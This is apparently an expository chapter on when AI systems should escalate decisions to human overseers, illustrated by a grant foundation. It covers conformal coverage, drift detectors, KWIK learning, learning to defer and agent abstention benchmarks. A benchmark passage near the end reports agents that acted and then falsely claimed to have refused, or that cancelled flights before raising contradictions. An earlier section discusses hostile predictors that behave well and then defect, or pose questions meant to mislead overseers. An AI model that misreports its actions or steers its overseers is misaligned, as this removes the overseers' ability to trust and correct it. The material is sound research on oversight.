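Weighting also reduces the effective number of cases in the file. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as (Σw)² / Σw², which gives 180 for the foundation's 500 cases. Some guarantees depend on the largest weight and reduce the number much more. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the weight is about 21 in one small region and about 0.99 everywhere else, and such guarantees treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller. The same reduction would leave the foundation with the equivalent of 24 cases.

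Every kind of new request must also have had some chance of appearing in the file, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally. The weighted method has a safeguard for requests that come close to breaking this condition, because it includes the new case's own weight in the total. Once that weight exceeds 5% of the total, the method can no longer exclude any answer at a 95% target, so it in effect abstains. If the weights on file add up to 500, this happens when a kind of request is more than about 26 times as common among new requests as in the file.

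Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured how often the safeguard operates. They compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, each method aiming to produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. On new data from conditions that were rare or absent in the training data, intervals from the 11 methods that always answer contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. The weighted method stayed near its target when it answered, but it abstained on 85% of the new points.

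Two of the seven datasets had a worse problem, because the readings stayed within familiar ranges but came to mean something different. In one, an air-quality sensor entered its first winter, and in the other, a set of jet engines developed a second type of fault. The weights stayed moderate and the method still gave answers, although its guarantee no longer applied. The same would happen if the panel's standards changed, since the requests would look the same as before.

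### Strange wording and decisive facts

A poetry festival might ask the foundation, in rhyming couplets, for two more weeks to file its report. No case on file looks like this, so p might be 1/501, but the panel would quickly grant the extension, as it has granted dozens of others. The request to transfer $4,000 to salaries uses the foundation's own form, and only one line of the attached budget mentions the director's brother. Many transfers on file use the same form, so p might be 60%, but the panel would refuse this one.

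The detector measured both distances correctly, but they are distances between texts. Saeed and colleagues use an embedding that averages over the tokens of its input. If a 400-token request is embedded this way, a 12-token line about the brother supplies 3% of the average. A detector that uses only the distance to the single nearest neighbour is especially easy to mislead here, because one earlier transfer on the same form is enough to make the request look familiar.

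Saeed and colleagues ran an experiment with both kinds of case. They fed models streams of 200 familiar cases followed by 200 from a changed source, and set each alarm to go off in at most 5% of unchanged streams. One alarm used nearest-neighbour distance. Another compared how often the model gave each answer with how often it had done so before. The table shows how many streams set off each alarm, for versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters:

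| Change halfway through the stream | Distance alarm | Answer-frequency alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New subject matter | 97%, 98% | 97%, 94% |
| Half the requests outside the listed categories | 98%, 98% | 94%, 98% |
| Different frequencies of the right answers | 0%, 0% | 95%, 99% |
| Altered lists of options | 1%, 0% | 70%, 64% |
| No change (false alarms) | 6%, 5% | 6%, 10% |

The distance alarm detected new topics very well, going off for almost every request outside the listed categories. But those requests lowered the models' accuracy by only 5 to 7 percentage points, because "none of the above" was among the options and the models often chose it. The alarm never went off when the researchers removed the correct option from a list, which was the one change that made every possible answer wrong. They had computed the embedding from the text of the case without its options, so that harmless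 rewording of the options would not trigger the alarm, and this also kept it from detecting a missing option.

Distance was also nearly useless for finding individual errors. A risk score based on it alone had an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. When Saeed and colleagues added distance to a score based mainly on the model's own uncertainty, the number of tests in which the error rate exceeded its target rose from 16 to 20 of 81 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger. Both models are small, and the tasks have fixed answers rather than an overseer's verdict, but a larger model would not by itself fix a detector whose input omits the decisive fact.

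Tests on reward models have mostly used differences much broader than one line in a budget. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trained a reward model to score each answer and also label it familiar or unfamiliar. The model distinguished ordinary chat, the familiar material, from reasoning problems, the unfamiliar material, about as accurately as the ideal model used for comparison. That would help a foundation whose assistant suddenly received tax questions. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) looks for something closer to a decisive difference, answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. It uses the reward model's internal features to compute an answer's Mahalanobis distance from those a language model gave before it was trained against that reward, then converts the distance into a p-value. Because the reward model learns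 these features from human preferences, they may reflect what people care about better than a general embedding does. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) instead uses disagreement among several reward models as a sign of unfamiliar input, which requires no measure of distance.

The foundation could have a language model read each request and list any facts that no earlier case contained and that might matter to the panel, such as a family tie or a new bank account. The number of such facts can replace distance in the p-value formula, and the limit on false alarms still holds (tied counts only make the test more cautious). To find out whether this score catches more of the requests that matter, staff could take 50 old requests, insert one fact into each, and ask the panel which of the altered requests it would now decide differently. They would then count how many of those each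 detector flags at the same false-alarm rate. The result would probably be too optimistic, because staff can insert only the kinds of fact they have already thought of.

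## Asking the overseer whenever candidate forecasters disagree

A request can closely resemble past ones and still raise a question that the foundation's file doesn't answer. Suppose every budget transfer on file was small, benefited nobody's relatives and came from a grantee with no overdue reports, and the panel approved them all. These approvals don't show which facts mattered. The panel may object to large sums, family benefits, overdue reports, any combination of these or none of them. All eight possible rules fit every verdict on file. But when a grantee asks to move $4,000 to the salary of the director's brother, four of the rules predict approval and four predict refusal.

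*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem *inductive ambiguity* and illustrates it with a parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learnt to distinguish them by brightness. More photographs of the same two kinds would not have helped. The network needed a way to detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and to ask its users about them. Similarly, the foundation's assistant could keep several candidate forecasters and ask the panel whenever the forecasters disagree.

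### Asking until the rules agree

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a strict version of this approach, known as *KWIK learning*:

1. The learner starts with a class H of candidate rules. One of them, h*, gives the true verdict on every case.
2. Cases arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them.
3. For each case x, the learner either makes a prediction within ε of h*(x) or outputs ⊥, which means "I don't know".
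4. After ⊥, and only then, the learner observes the verdict, possibly with noise.

The chance that the learner ever makes a prediction outside this margin must be at most δ, and the number of times it outputs ⊥ must stay below a fixed bound. The threshold guarantees for the foundation allowed some share of accepted forecasts to be wrong and required new cases to resemble the calibration set. KWIK learning doesn't require this resemblance, so its guarantee holds however the mix of requests changes.

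If H is finite and the verdicts contain no noise, the *enumeration algorithm* meets this standard without making any mistakes. It keeps every rule that fits the verdicts so far and acts on their prediction when they all agree. Otherwise, it asks the overseer and deletes the rules that predicted the wrong verdict. Each question eliminates at least one rule and the correct rule always stays, so the algorithm asks at most |H| − 1 questions.

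With eight rules, the limit is seven. The foundation would reach it if the panel objects to all three things and requests arrive in the order below. The panel refuses every one of these requests, and each refusal deletes only one rule:

| Question | Objections the request raises | The deleted rule objects to | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large sum, family, overdue report | Nothing | 7 |
| 2 | Large sum, family | Overdue reports | 6 |
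| 3 | Large sum, overdue report | Family benefits | 5 |
| 4 | Family, overdue report | Large sums | 4 |
| 5 | Large sum | Family benefits and overdue reports | 3 |
| 6 | Family | Large sums and overdue reports | 2 |
| 7 | Overdue report | Large sums and family benefits | 1 |

On the first request, seven of the eight rules predicted refusal. An ensemble that used this vote as a confidence score would report 87.5%, which might be enough for the assistant to act. The enumeration algorithm still queries the overseer, because the eighth rule could be correct.

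Three questions could have been enough if the requests that each raise a single objection had come first. But the assistant doesn't choose the order of requests, and in the worst order the number of questions grows very quickly. Ten possible objections give 1,024 rules and up to 1,023 questions, which would take ten months of the panel's time. Twenty objections can lead to more than a million questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) also notes that storing all the remaining rules can take an exponential amount of memory.

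The assistant has to ask so many questions largely because it is not allowed to make mistakes. Suppose there are ten possible objections, and the assistant refuses every request that raises one the panel has not yet dismissed. If someone corrects each wrong refusal, it will make at most ten. In a similar example from Li and colleagues, with n yes-or-no features, a learner that guesses makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a learner that never guesses may have to ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with n. Where a wrong refusal does little harm and grantees can appeal, the foundation might reasonably prefer to let the assistant guess.

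Noise also raises the cost. One hasty verdict would make the enumeration algorithm delete the correct rule permanently, so a learner with noisy verdicts has to ask about the same thing many times. To estimate the probability behind a repeated yes-or-no observation to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, Li and colleagues use

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

observations. Suppose the assistant needs to know, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, how often panel members approve one kind of request. The formula gives 185 independent votes, or 62 deliberations by a panel of three.

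### Christiano's open problem

A written list of rules is easy to check for disagreement, but a modern forecaster is usually a single large model that nobody can take apart into rules. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, on Arbital, Christiano asked what could be guaranteed for such a predictor. In his setup, the system answers 100,000 questions a day, and a human has time to answer one of them. A day is good if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable and bad otherwise. The aim is to choose the human's question each day to minimize the number of bad days.

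He makes two generous assumptions about the predictor, both in terms of *log loss*. The loss on a question is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor assigned to the human's actual answer.

- Some good-enough predictor exists, and any predictor whose expected loss over a day is less than one bit above that predictor's is also acceptable.
- On any sequence of training questions, the system's total loss is at most 10 bits above that of the good-enough predictor.

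Random questions are a very slow way to find a rare mistake, though they have other uses. If the human answers one a day, the number of bad days can reach about 1,000,000. On a bad day, the system's expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least one bit too high, so a random question reveals at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. The system can lose only 10 bits in total before it has learnt enough, which may take 10 × 100,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years. On the same assumptions, a foundation whose panel heard 100 random cases a month out of 10,000 could have about 1,000 bad months.

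Christiano doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, but he did not prove this. His hard case has roughly 1,000 equally plausible models, each with one prediction that none of the others share. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a predictor that mixes 1,024 such models loses at most 10 bits before the right one is identified. But the human's answer to an unusual question tests only one model, much as each refusal in the table deleted only one rule.

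Suppose the predictor keeps an explicit set of weighted hypotheses, and those as good as the good-enough predictor hold at least a thousandth of the total weight. Known methods can then limit the number of bad days to about 1,000. Each day, the system finds the question on which its hypotheses disagree most and asks the human. For the foundation, 1,000 well-chosen questions would take ten months, assuming the assistant updates its hypotheses after each answer.

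An opaque predictor gives only its final probabilities. Suppose it forecasts a 50% chance that the panel will approve an extension. The good-enough predictor might also give 50%, because the panel is divided, and asking would then reveal no fault in the forecast. Or it might give 99%, in which case the answer would be very informative. Christiano needed to know how far apart the two predictors were, but he saw no clear way to estimate this without access to the hypotheses. He considered using the predictor to generate questions that it would answer badly, but this runs into the same difficulty, since a bad answer is useful only if a better predictor would have done better.

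Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty try to measure this gap, and they may work well on ordinary cases. Christiano wanted a guarantee that would hold even if the predictor's errors were adversarial, and he accepted that the problem might be impossible. He thought it was harder still in a second version, where a predicted answer can depend on the system's answers to smaller questions, which depend on even smaller ones. One bad prediction far down the tree can then spoil the answer at the top. Drawing questions at random would be hopeless if there were a separate question for every string of up to 100 bits.

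### Waiting for questions to arise naturally

Searching for the question that candidates disagree about most creates another danger when some of them may be hostile. Jessica Taylor, in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, considers n predictors. One is good, but nobody knows which, and the others may be arbitrarily bad. A hostile predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question because of the effect of a human reading it. At the foundation, such a search might produce an invented grant request whose text misleads the panel about an unrelated matter.

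Taylor therefore has the system take questions only as they arrive:

1. For each new question, compare the predictions of the predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If they disagree significantly, ask the human, use the human's answer and score every predictor against it.
3. Otherwise, act on the prediction they share.

A hostile predictor can still wait for a particular question to come up, but it can't write the question. Taylor argues that a question which arises in normal use is unlikely to be dangerous to ask if the rest of the system is sound. A hostile predictor also can't turn even one decision against the overseer by giving good answers for years and then a bad one, because the good predictor would disagree and the case would go to the human. This safeguard works only while the good predictor's score is high enough for its disagreement to send the case to the human.

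Waiting is a practical problem because the predictors may first disagree when nobody has time to deliberate. Taylor's partial remedy is to look ahead for questions that will probably come up and ask early about one on which the predictors disagree. For example, the foundation's assistant could check the reports due next month. She would limit this search to a modest number of possible questions and give it no access to the predictors' internals, so that no predictor could steer it toward a harmful question.

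She hoped to prove that the scheme would ask few questions but did not. The enumeration bound covers the special case in which the good predictor is exactly right and verdicts have no noise. For probabilistic predictions, the number of questions depends on the threshold for significant disagreement, which she left open. A low threshold would send the panel many cases on which the predictors differ only slightly, and a high one would let the assistant act on cases where the good predictor was somewhat uncertain.

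### Guarantees for agents that ask for help

Later work extended these ideas from answering questions to taking actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that weights many models of the world by how well they have predicted events. It selects models from most to least probable until they cover a chosen share β of its belief, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

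Suppose β is 95% and four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The agent keeps the first three. Paying a grant early has an expected reward of 0.9 in the first two models and 0.1 in the third, while holding the payment gives 0.6 in all three. The agent holds the payment, although paying early has the higher average expected reward.

To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's worst-case value plus a random positive amount. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 15%. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0. Most of the protection therefore comes from the agent's cautious actions, and the mentor mainly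 shows the agent what it is missing.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove that, with β high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given class, even if its designers cannot specify which event they fear. For example, if the foundation has never lent its name to an election campaign, the agent would be unlikely to do so before the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models and that observed rewards never fall to zero. The general form of the agent is computationally intractable, so nobody could run it.

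Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measured errors in a way that suits irreversible harm. Each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. A 0.01% risk per decision becomes a 63% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 decisions.

They first show that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of cases will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible cases into more sections than the agent can ask about, and the right action in each section is independent of the right actions in the others. The agent therefore has to guess in most sections, and the small risks add up.

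Their positive result requires a known class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. It also requires *local generalization*, which means that using the mentor's action from a similar case increases the risk by at most a constant times the distance between the cases. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times, and follows a policy drawn according to those weights. It also asks unless it has already consulted the mentor on a similar case and the mentor took the action that the drawn policy now proposes. As the number of decisions grows, the share of cases on which it asks falls to zero, and so does its total extra risk compared with the mentor. Because this guarantee is relative to the mentor, the agent may be unsafe if the mentor is.

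Neither bound improves fast enough to help the foundation. With n features per case and T decisions, the bound on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the bound on extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) × ln T. For five features and 10,000 decisions, leaving out constants and other factors, that gives about 6,600 questions and an extra risk of 4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

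### Abstaining among planted cases

In another model, by Goel and colleagues, the learner has no mentor but may abstain. Ordinary cases come from one fixed distribution, but an adversary can add any number of others, and the learner isn't told which cases were planted. Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, while an abstention counts against the learner only on an ordinary case. All true verdicts, including those on planted cases, follow one fixed rule from a known class.

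The results depend on the *VC dimension* d of that class, which is the largest number of cases on which its rules can produce every possible combination of verdicts. The eight transfer rules have d = 3, because they produce all eight combinations of verdicts on three requests that each raise a different objection.

For a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary cases, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for any β > 0,

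mistakes ≤ d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3), and expected needless abstentions ≤ 2T/β.

With d = 3 and both T and β at 10,000, the learner makes at most 96 mistakes and, on average, at most two needless abstentions. Enumeration does better on eight rules, asking seven questions and making no mistakes. The new bound is useful for infinite classes, such as rules of the form "approve any transfer below a certain sum". Enumeration might never finish on such a class, because the next request can always fall between the largest sum approved and the smallest sum refused.

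A learner that doesn't know the distribution can do much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the total of mistakes and needless abstentions can then grow at least as fast as √T, even when d = 1. Their adversary presents blocks of cases, only one of which is ordinary, and the learner can't tell in which block abstaining will count against it. Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, and Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off. If the adversary fixes the planted cases in advance, a learner can keep mistakes to the order of T^α and needless abstentions to the order of d × T^(1−α), for any 0 ≤ α < 1. With d = 1, T = 10,000 and constants left out, the foundation could have 100 of each, or 10 mistakes and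 1,000 needless abstentions. For adversaries that react to the learner, the known guarantees apply only to classes with more structure.

These learners also receive verdicts that the foundation would not have. In the main version they see the true verdict after every case, and in a "censored" version they see it after every prediction but not after an abstention. That feedback suits the example Blanchard and colleagues use, in which a processor predicts which way a program will branch and the correct answer is soon available. At the foundation, the panel gives a verdict only when the assistant escalates, so KWIK learning and the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues fit much better.

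### When every candidate is wrong

All of these guarantees assume that one of the candidates is correct. None of the eight transfer rules contains an objection to politics, so all eight predict that the panel would approve the request to use the foundation's name in an election campaign. The assistant therefore approves it without asking, although the panel would have refused.

An assistant can't tell from the number of questions it has asked whether the correct rule is missing from its list. The KWIK definition requires the limit on questions to hold even when the correct rule is missing from the class, although the predictions may then be wrong. With yes-or-no verdicts, the enumeration algorithm can't discover that the correct rule is missing. It asks only when its remaining rules disagree, so at least one rule fits whichever verdict the panel gives, and stays on the list. An assistant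 that starts with eight rules and stops asking after seven questions may have found the right one, or may be left with the last of eight wrong ones.

Adding an objection to politics would fix this case but double the list to 16 rules, with up to 15 questions. Each further objection doubles the list again. Six possible objections need at most 63 questions, which the panel could answer within a month, but seven could need 127. A longer list is more likely to include the right rule, but it can require more deliberation. Dropping the assumption that the list includes the right rule can also require many more verdicts. Taylor and colleagues cite a version of KWIK learning by Szita and Szepesvári that works in some cases where the right rule is missing, but the number of verdicts it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

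A novelty check can catch some cases that a disagreement check misses. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues refers a case to the overseer if it is far from all earlier questions, even when every candidate agrees, so it would probably catch the campaign request. A disagreement check would catch the transfer to the director's brother, which a novelty check based on distance between texts could easily miss. Neither check would catch a decisive fact that appears on a familiar form but in none of the candidate rules.

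Using several language models as the candidates doesn't guarantee that one of them will be right. In the Supreme Court study by Zheng and colleagues, models with no information about the justice were wrong on about 91% of dissents, so an average pair of models must have been wrong together on at least 82% of them. A system that asks the overseer only when the models disagree would have acted on those shared errors without asking.

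Suppose the foundation uses two models that are each wrong on 100 of 10,000 requests, and they share 50 of those errors. The models disagree on 100 cases, 50 where only the first is wrong and 50 where only the second is. The panel has just enough time to hear these, but the 50 shared errors go unflagged. A third model with the same 50 errors and another 50 of its own would increase the flagged cases to 150, more than the panel can hear, and still leave the shared errors unflagged.

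## Dividing scarce deliberation among escalated cases

At the 94% threshold, the foundation's weaker forecaster escalates 4,000 decisions a month to a panel that can hear 100. Checks for novelty and disagreement add more cases.

If the other 3,900 cases wait their turn, the backlog reaches 46,800 after a year, and the panel would need 39 years to clear it. Delay does make sense for a case that will become clear with time, such as a request for early payment from a grantee whose progress report is due next week.

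A looser target would add errors and still leave many cases without a hearing. If the foundation lowers the threshold from 94% to 90%, the assistant accepts 8,000 cases instead of 6,000, but 1,900 cases still get no hearing. In the foundation's file, 10 of the 100 forecasts scored between 90% and 94% were wrong, so the extra 2,000 actions would include about 200 errors.

The assistant can handle many small requests with safe defaults, such as holding a payment or granting a provisional extension. But suppose holding a payment costs the grantee $50 on average, and the forecast has a 10% chance of being wrong. If an error would cost $2,000, acting has an expected cost of $200, so the assistant should hold the payment. It should act if an error would cost only $150, because the expected cost is then $15, less than the $50 cost of holding.

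### A middle tier before the panel

The foundation can also add a step between the first forecast and the panel, such as searching for more evidence, running a slower model or asking a single human reviewer.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested searching for evidence when a language model is uncertain. The model judges whether an answer to a factual question is correct, and the system accepts the verdict if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the model to judge again, applying a second threshold to the new verdict. Cases that miss both thresholds are meant to go to human review, which the researchers did not implement.

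On one set of questions, the search raised coverage from 7% to 82% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with an error target of 20%. The gain depended on that lenient target, as the same system covered 2% of cases at a target of 10%. At 5%, no judge covered more than 21% on any of the four question sets. The search also made the model less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. When the researchers repeated the searches on two question sets three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the average error rate stayed below the target.

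Their error guarantee holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their method searches all pairs for the one with the highest coverage. They also report a Bonferroni-corrected version. With 500 verdicts there could be 250,000 pairs, and under that correction the foundation would need 288 accepted forecasts without an error to certify a 5% error rate, compared with 45 for a single pair. Fixed-sequence testing on a short list of pairs would avoid this increase.

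A search can only supply facts. At the foundation, it might show that the new employee is the director's brother, but not how the panel would weigh that if the panel has never considered a family tie.

A slower model can reason for longer about the same facts. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, had three language models debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. After each round, their system looks up the k past debates whose averaged probabilities were most similar and computes a lower bound on the chance that the current answer is right:

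L = (share of the k answers that were right) − (allowance for differences between the debates) − √(ln(12/δ) / 2k).

The 12 comes from four rounds and three possible values of k. If L reaches the threshold, the system acts. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the fourth round the case goes to a human.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, the system acted on 84% of cases and was right on 96% of those. Wang and colleagues emphasise that it used only 9% to 12% of its error budget on the four datasets where it worked well. This is weak evidence of safety, because the budgets were very large. On BIG-Bench Hard, the budget allowed wrong actions on 33% of all cases, but the system would have been wrong on only about 8% if it had acted on every final answer. The researchers had also chosen the budgets so that the system would use at most a tenth of them on held-out training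 data. An ordinary confidence threshold, tuned to the same coverage, matched the system's accuracy to within half a percentage point.

The foundation's file is too small for this bound. Even if all 500 past forecasts had been right and k were 500, the last term with δ = 3% would be 7.7 percentage points, so L could not exceed 92%. Debate may still be useful. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, the models were right about 80% of the time in their first-round answers and about 84% in their final answers.

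A single reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each case can decide 450 in 150 hours. With all these measures, a month might look like this:

| Tier | Cases that arrive | Cases settled there |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence and a second forecast | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Safe default | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| One reviewer | 500 | 450 |
| Panel | 50 | 50 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how many cases the tiers before the panel would have to handle. Those tiers would also add errors. If 5% of the second forecasts are wrong, the first tier alone makes 100 mistakes a month, twice as many as the panel could correct even if every forecast it reviewed were wrong. The foundation has to calibrate the second forecast on the cases that reach that tier, as with the later judges in a cascade.

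### Ranking cases by the loss a hearing avoids

The panel hears only 50 flagged cases in the table because the foundation keeps its other 50 hearings for audits, random checks that estimate the error rate among unflagged forecasts. In the earlier example month with the stronger forecaster, 60 of the 100 flagged forecasts were wrong. If the panel heard a random half of them, it would correct an average of 30 errors and leave 30. The 50 audits would find an average of 0.2 errors, because only 40 of the 9,900 unflagged forecasts were wrong. The foundation gives up about 30 corrections a month to estimate the error rate among unflagged forecasts, unless it can choose well which 50 flagged cases to hear.

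The best choice is rarely the 50 cases with the lowest confidence. Let q be the chance that the forecast is wrong, L the loss if the assistant acts on a wrong forecast, and u the share of that loss the foundation can later undo. If the assistant would otherwise act, a hearing avoids an expected loss of

q × L × (1 − u).

| Request | Confidence | Loss if wrong | Share that can be undone | Expected loss avoided |
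|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week extension | 55% | $150 | 0% | $68 |
| Budget transfer | 80% | $2,000 | 50% | $200 |
| Payment to a new bank account | 92% | $10,000 | 10% | $720 |
| Ending a grant | 97% | $100,000 | 20% | $2,400 |

Ranking by expected loss here reverses the order that ranking by confidence would give. With the 94% threshold, the assistant would end the grant without asking anyone, so the foundation should rank all 10,000 decisions, not just the 4,000 that fall below the threshold. It should also count a loss as reversible only if someone is likely to notice the error in time. If the assistant would otherwise use a safe default, the hearing avoids only the loss from that default.

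When the calendar is full, hearing one case means leaving another unheard, so it is no longer enough to compare the risk of an error with the $100 cost of a deliberation, as Chow's rule does. The budget transfer passes that test because its risk is $200. But if hearing it displaced the 50th case on the list, where a hearing would avoid a loss of $700, the panel would prevent $500 less in losses. A long list of unheard cases worth $700 each would be a good reason to pay for a second panel.

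The ranking is only as reliable as its estimates of q. If the chance of wrongly ending a grant is 0.3% rather than 3%, the hearing is worth $240. The foundation has too few verdicts on such decisions to tell which rate is right, which is one more reason for the panel to hear all of them. The panel may also want to favor cases on which the forecaster lacks information, since verdicts on those cases improve later forecasts.

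Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested cost-based escalation in content moderation. They trained a small regression to predict whether a language model's decision was right. Its inputs included the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had flagged missing evidence or a gap in the policy. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, got 150 of about 900 test decisions wrong. The regression sent 148 decisions to reviewers, while the best single measure of confidence sent 331. Reported costs were $38 with the regression, $132 with the single measure, and $127 when every decision was trusted.

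The $38 total is too low. If 150 missed errors cost $127, each costs about 85 cents. The researchers priced a review at about 64% of an error, or 54 cents, so 148 reviews would cost $80. Their formula adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts that amount for each error caught, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice. Judging by the published scores, escalation caught about 100 of the 150 errors. Counting each review and each missed error once, the total is roughly $120 for the regression and more than $200 for the simpler measure. The regression is clearly the better way to choose cases, but at these prices it costs only slightly less than the $127 for having no reviewers.

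The two special answers could still help the foundation choose a tier. A request with a missing bank statement needs a phone call from a staff member, but a request that no past ruling covers needs the panel.

### When the reviewer is more likely to be wrong

Bachar and colleagues assume that reviewers correct every error sent to them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) do not make that assumption in *Predict Responsibly*, and call their approach *learning to defer*. They imagine a model that screens for melanoma but is poor at detecting a form without pigment. A confidence threshold would send the model's low-confidence cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting that form, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

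Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule when all mistakes cost the same. The system should defer when

P(human is right | case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | case).

If the loss from consulting the human is a fraction c of the loss from a mistake, the left side falls by c. When the human is equally reliable on every case, the left side is constant and the rule is an ordinary confidence threshold. Madras and colleagues prove the same equivalence for their version of the rule.

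The foundation's panel fits that special case. The assistant is trying to predict the panel's considered verdict, so a properly conducted deliberation is right by definition, and learning to defer adds nothing to Chow's rule. The single reviewer, however, can disagree with the panel. Suppose the accuracies on two kinds of request are as follows:

| Request | Assistant is right | Reviewer is right |
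|---|---|---|
| Two-week extension | 70% | 60% |
| Payment to a new bank account | 90% | 98% |

An 80% confidence threshold sends extension requests to the reviewer and leaves payment requests to the assistant. With 100 requests of each kind, the reviewer makes 40 errors on extensions and the assistant makes 10 on payments, for a total of 50. Learning to defer swaps the assignments, so the assistant makes 30 errors on extensions and the reviewer makes 2 on payments, for a total of 32. The reviewer is better than the assistant at payments because she can phone the grantee, and worse at extensions because she is stricter than the panel.

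Madras and colleagues tested the idea on two real datasets, one on reoffending and one on patients' health, using a second classifier to simulate the human. In one experiment, they gave the simulated human extra information but made it inconsistent by reversing 30% of its decisions about some people. It was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two beat either alone. On the reoffending data, the system that had learnt to defer was more accurate at every deferral rate they compared than one that deferred based only on its own uncertainty. It passed on more of the cases that the simulated human handled well.

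Mozannar and Sontag train the forecaster and the deferral rule together by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. The training loss rewards the right answer on every case and also rewards "defer" on cases the human got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores for the answers and for "defer" are then proportional to the two probabilities in the rule. Joint training matters most for a model of limited capacity, which can specialize in the cases the human gets wrong. A large language model is probably flexible enough for the foundation to estimate the two accuracies separately and compare them.

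Later researchers extended the method to several experts, which would suit a foundation with more than one reviewer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that even with one expert, minimising many of these training losses is not guaranteed to find a perfect division of labour when one is available to the model.

To estimate the reviewer's accuracy, the foundation needs cases that both she and the panel have decided. She could judge 50 old extensions from the file without seeing the outcomes, which would take about 17 hours.

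### Agents that have to stop before they act

Routing is useless if the agent acts before the case reaches anyone. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask about the other, which differed by a single detail, such as a missing parameter or conflicting records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back.

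Stakes also made little difference to how often the models refused. They refused about 63% of the time when the flawed task would have changed something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% when it was only a request for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then claimed to have refused. In another 17.8%, it took no critical action but didn't clearly refuse or ask for clarification. At the foundation, a case of the second kind would remain undecided and never enter the panel's queue. The foundation should therefore use ordinary software to block payments and outgoing letters until the routing rule has cleared them, and to place every blocked case in a queue.

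Claude Code's auto mode also puts a check outside the agent. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), it combines built-in rules with a two-stage classifier that reads the session transcript. File operations that Claude Code already allows inside the working directory skip the classifier, so the system spends less effort on these routine actions. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that a project's settings files cannot turn on auto mode. A foundation would want the same protection, since a grantee who could change the routing rule could avoid review.

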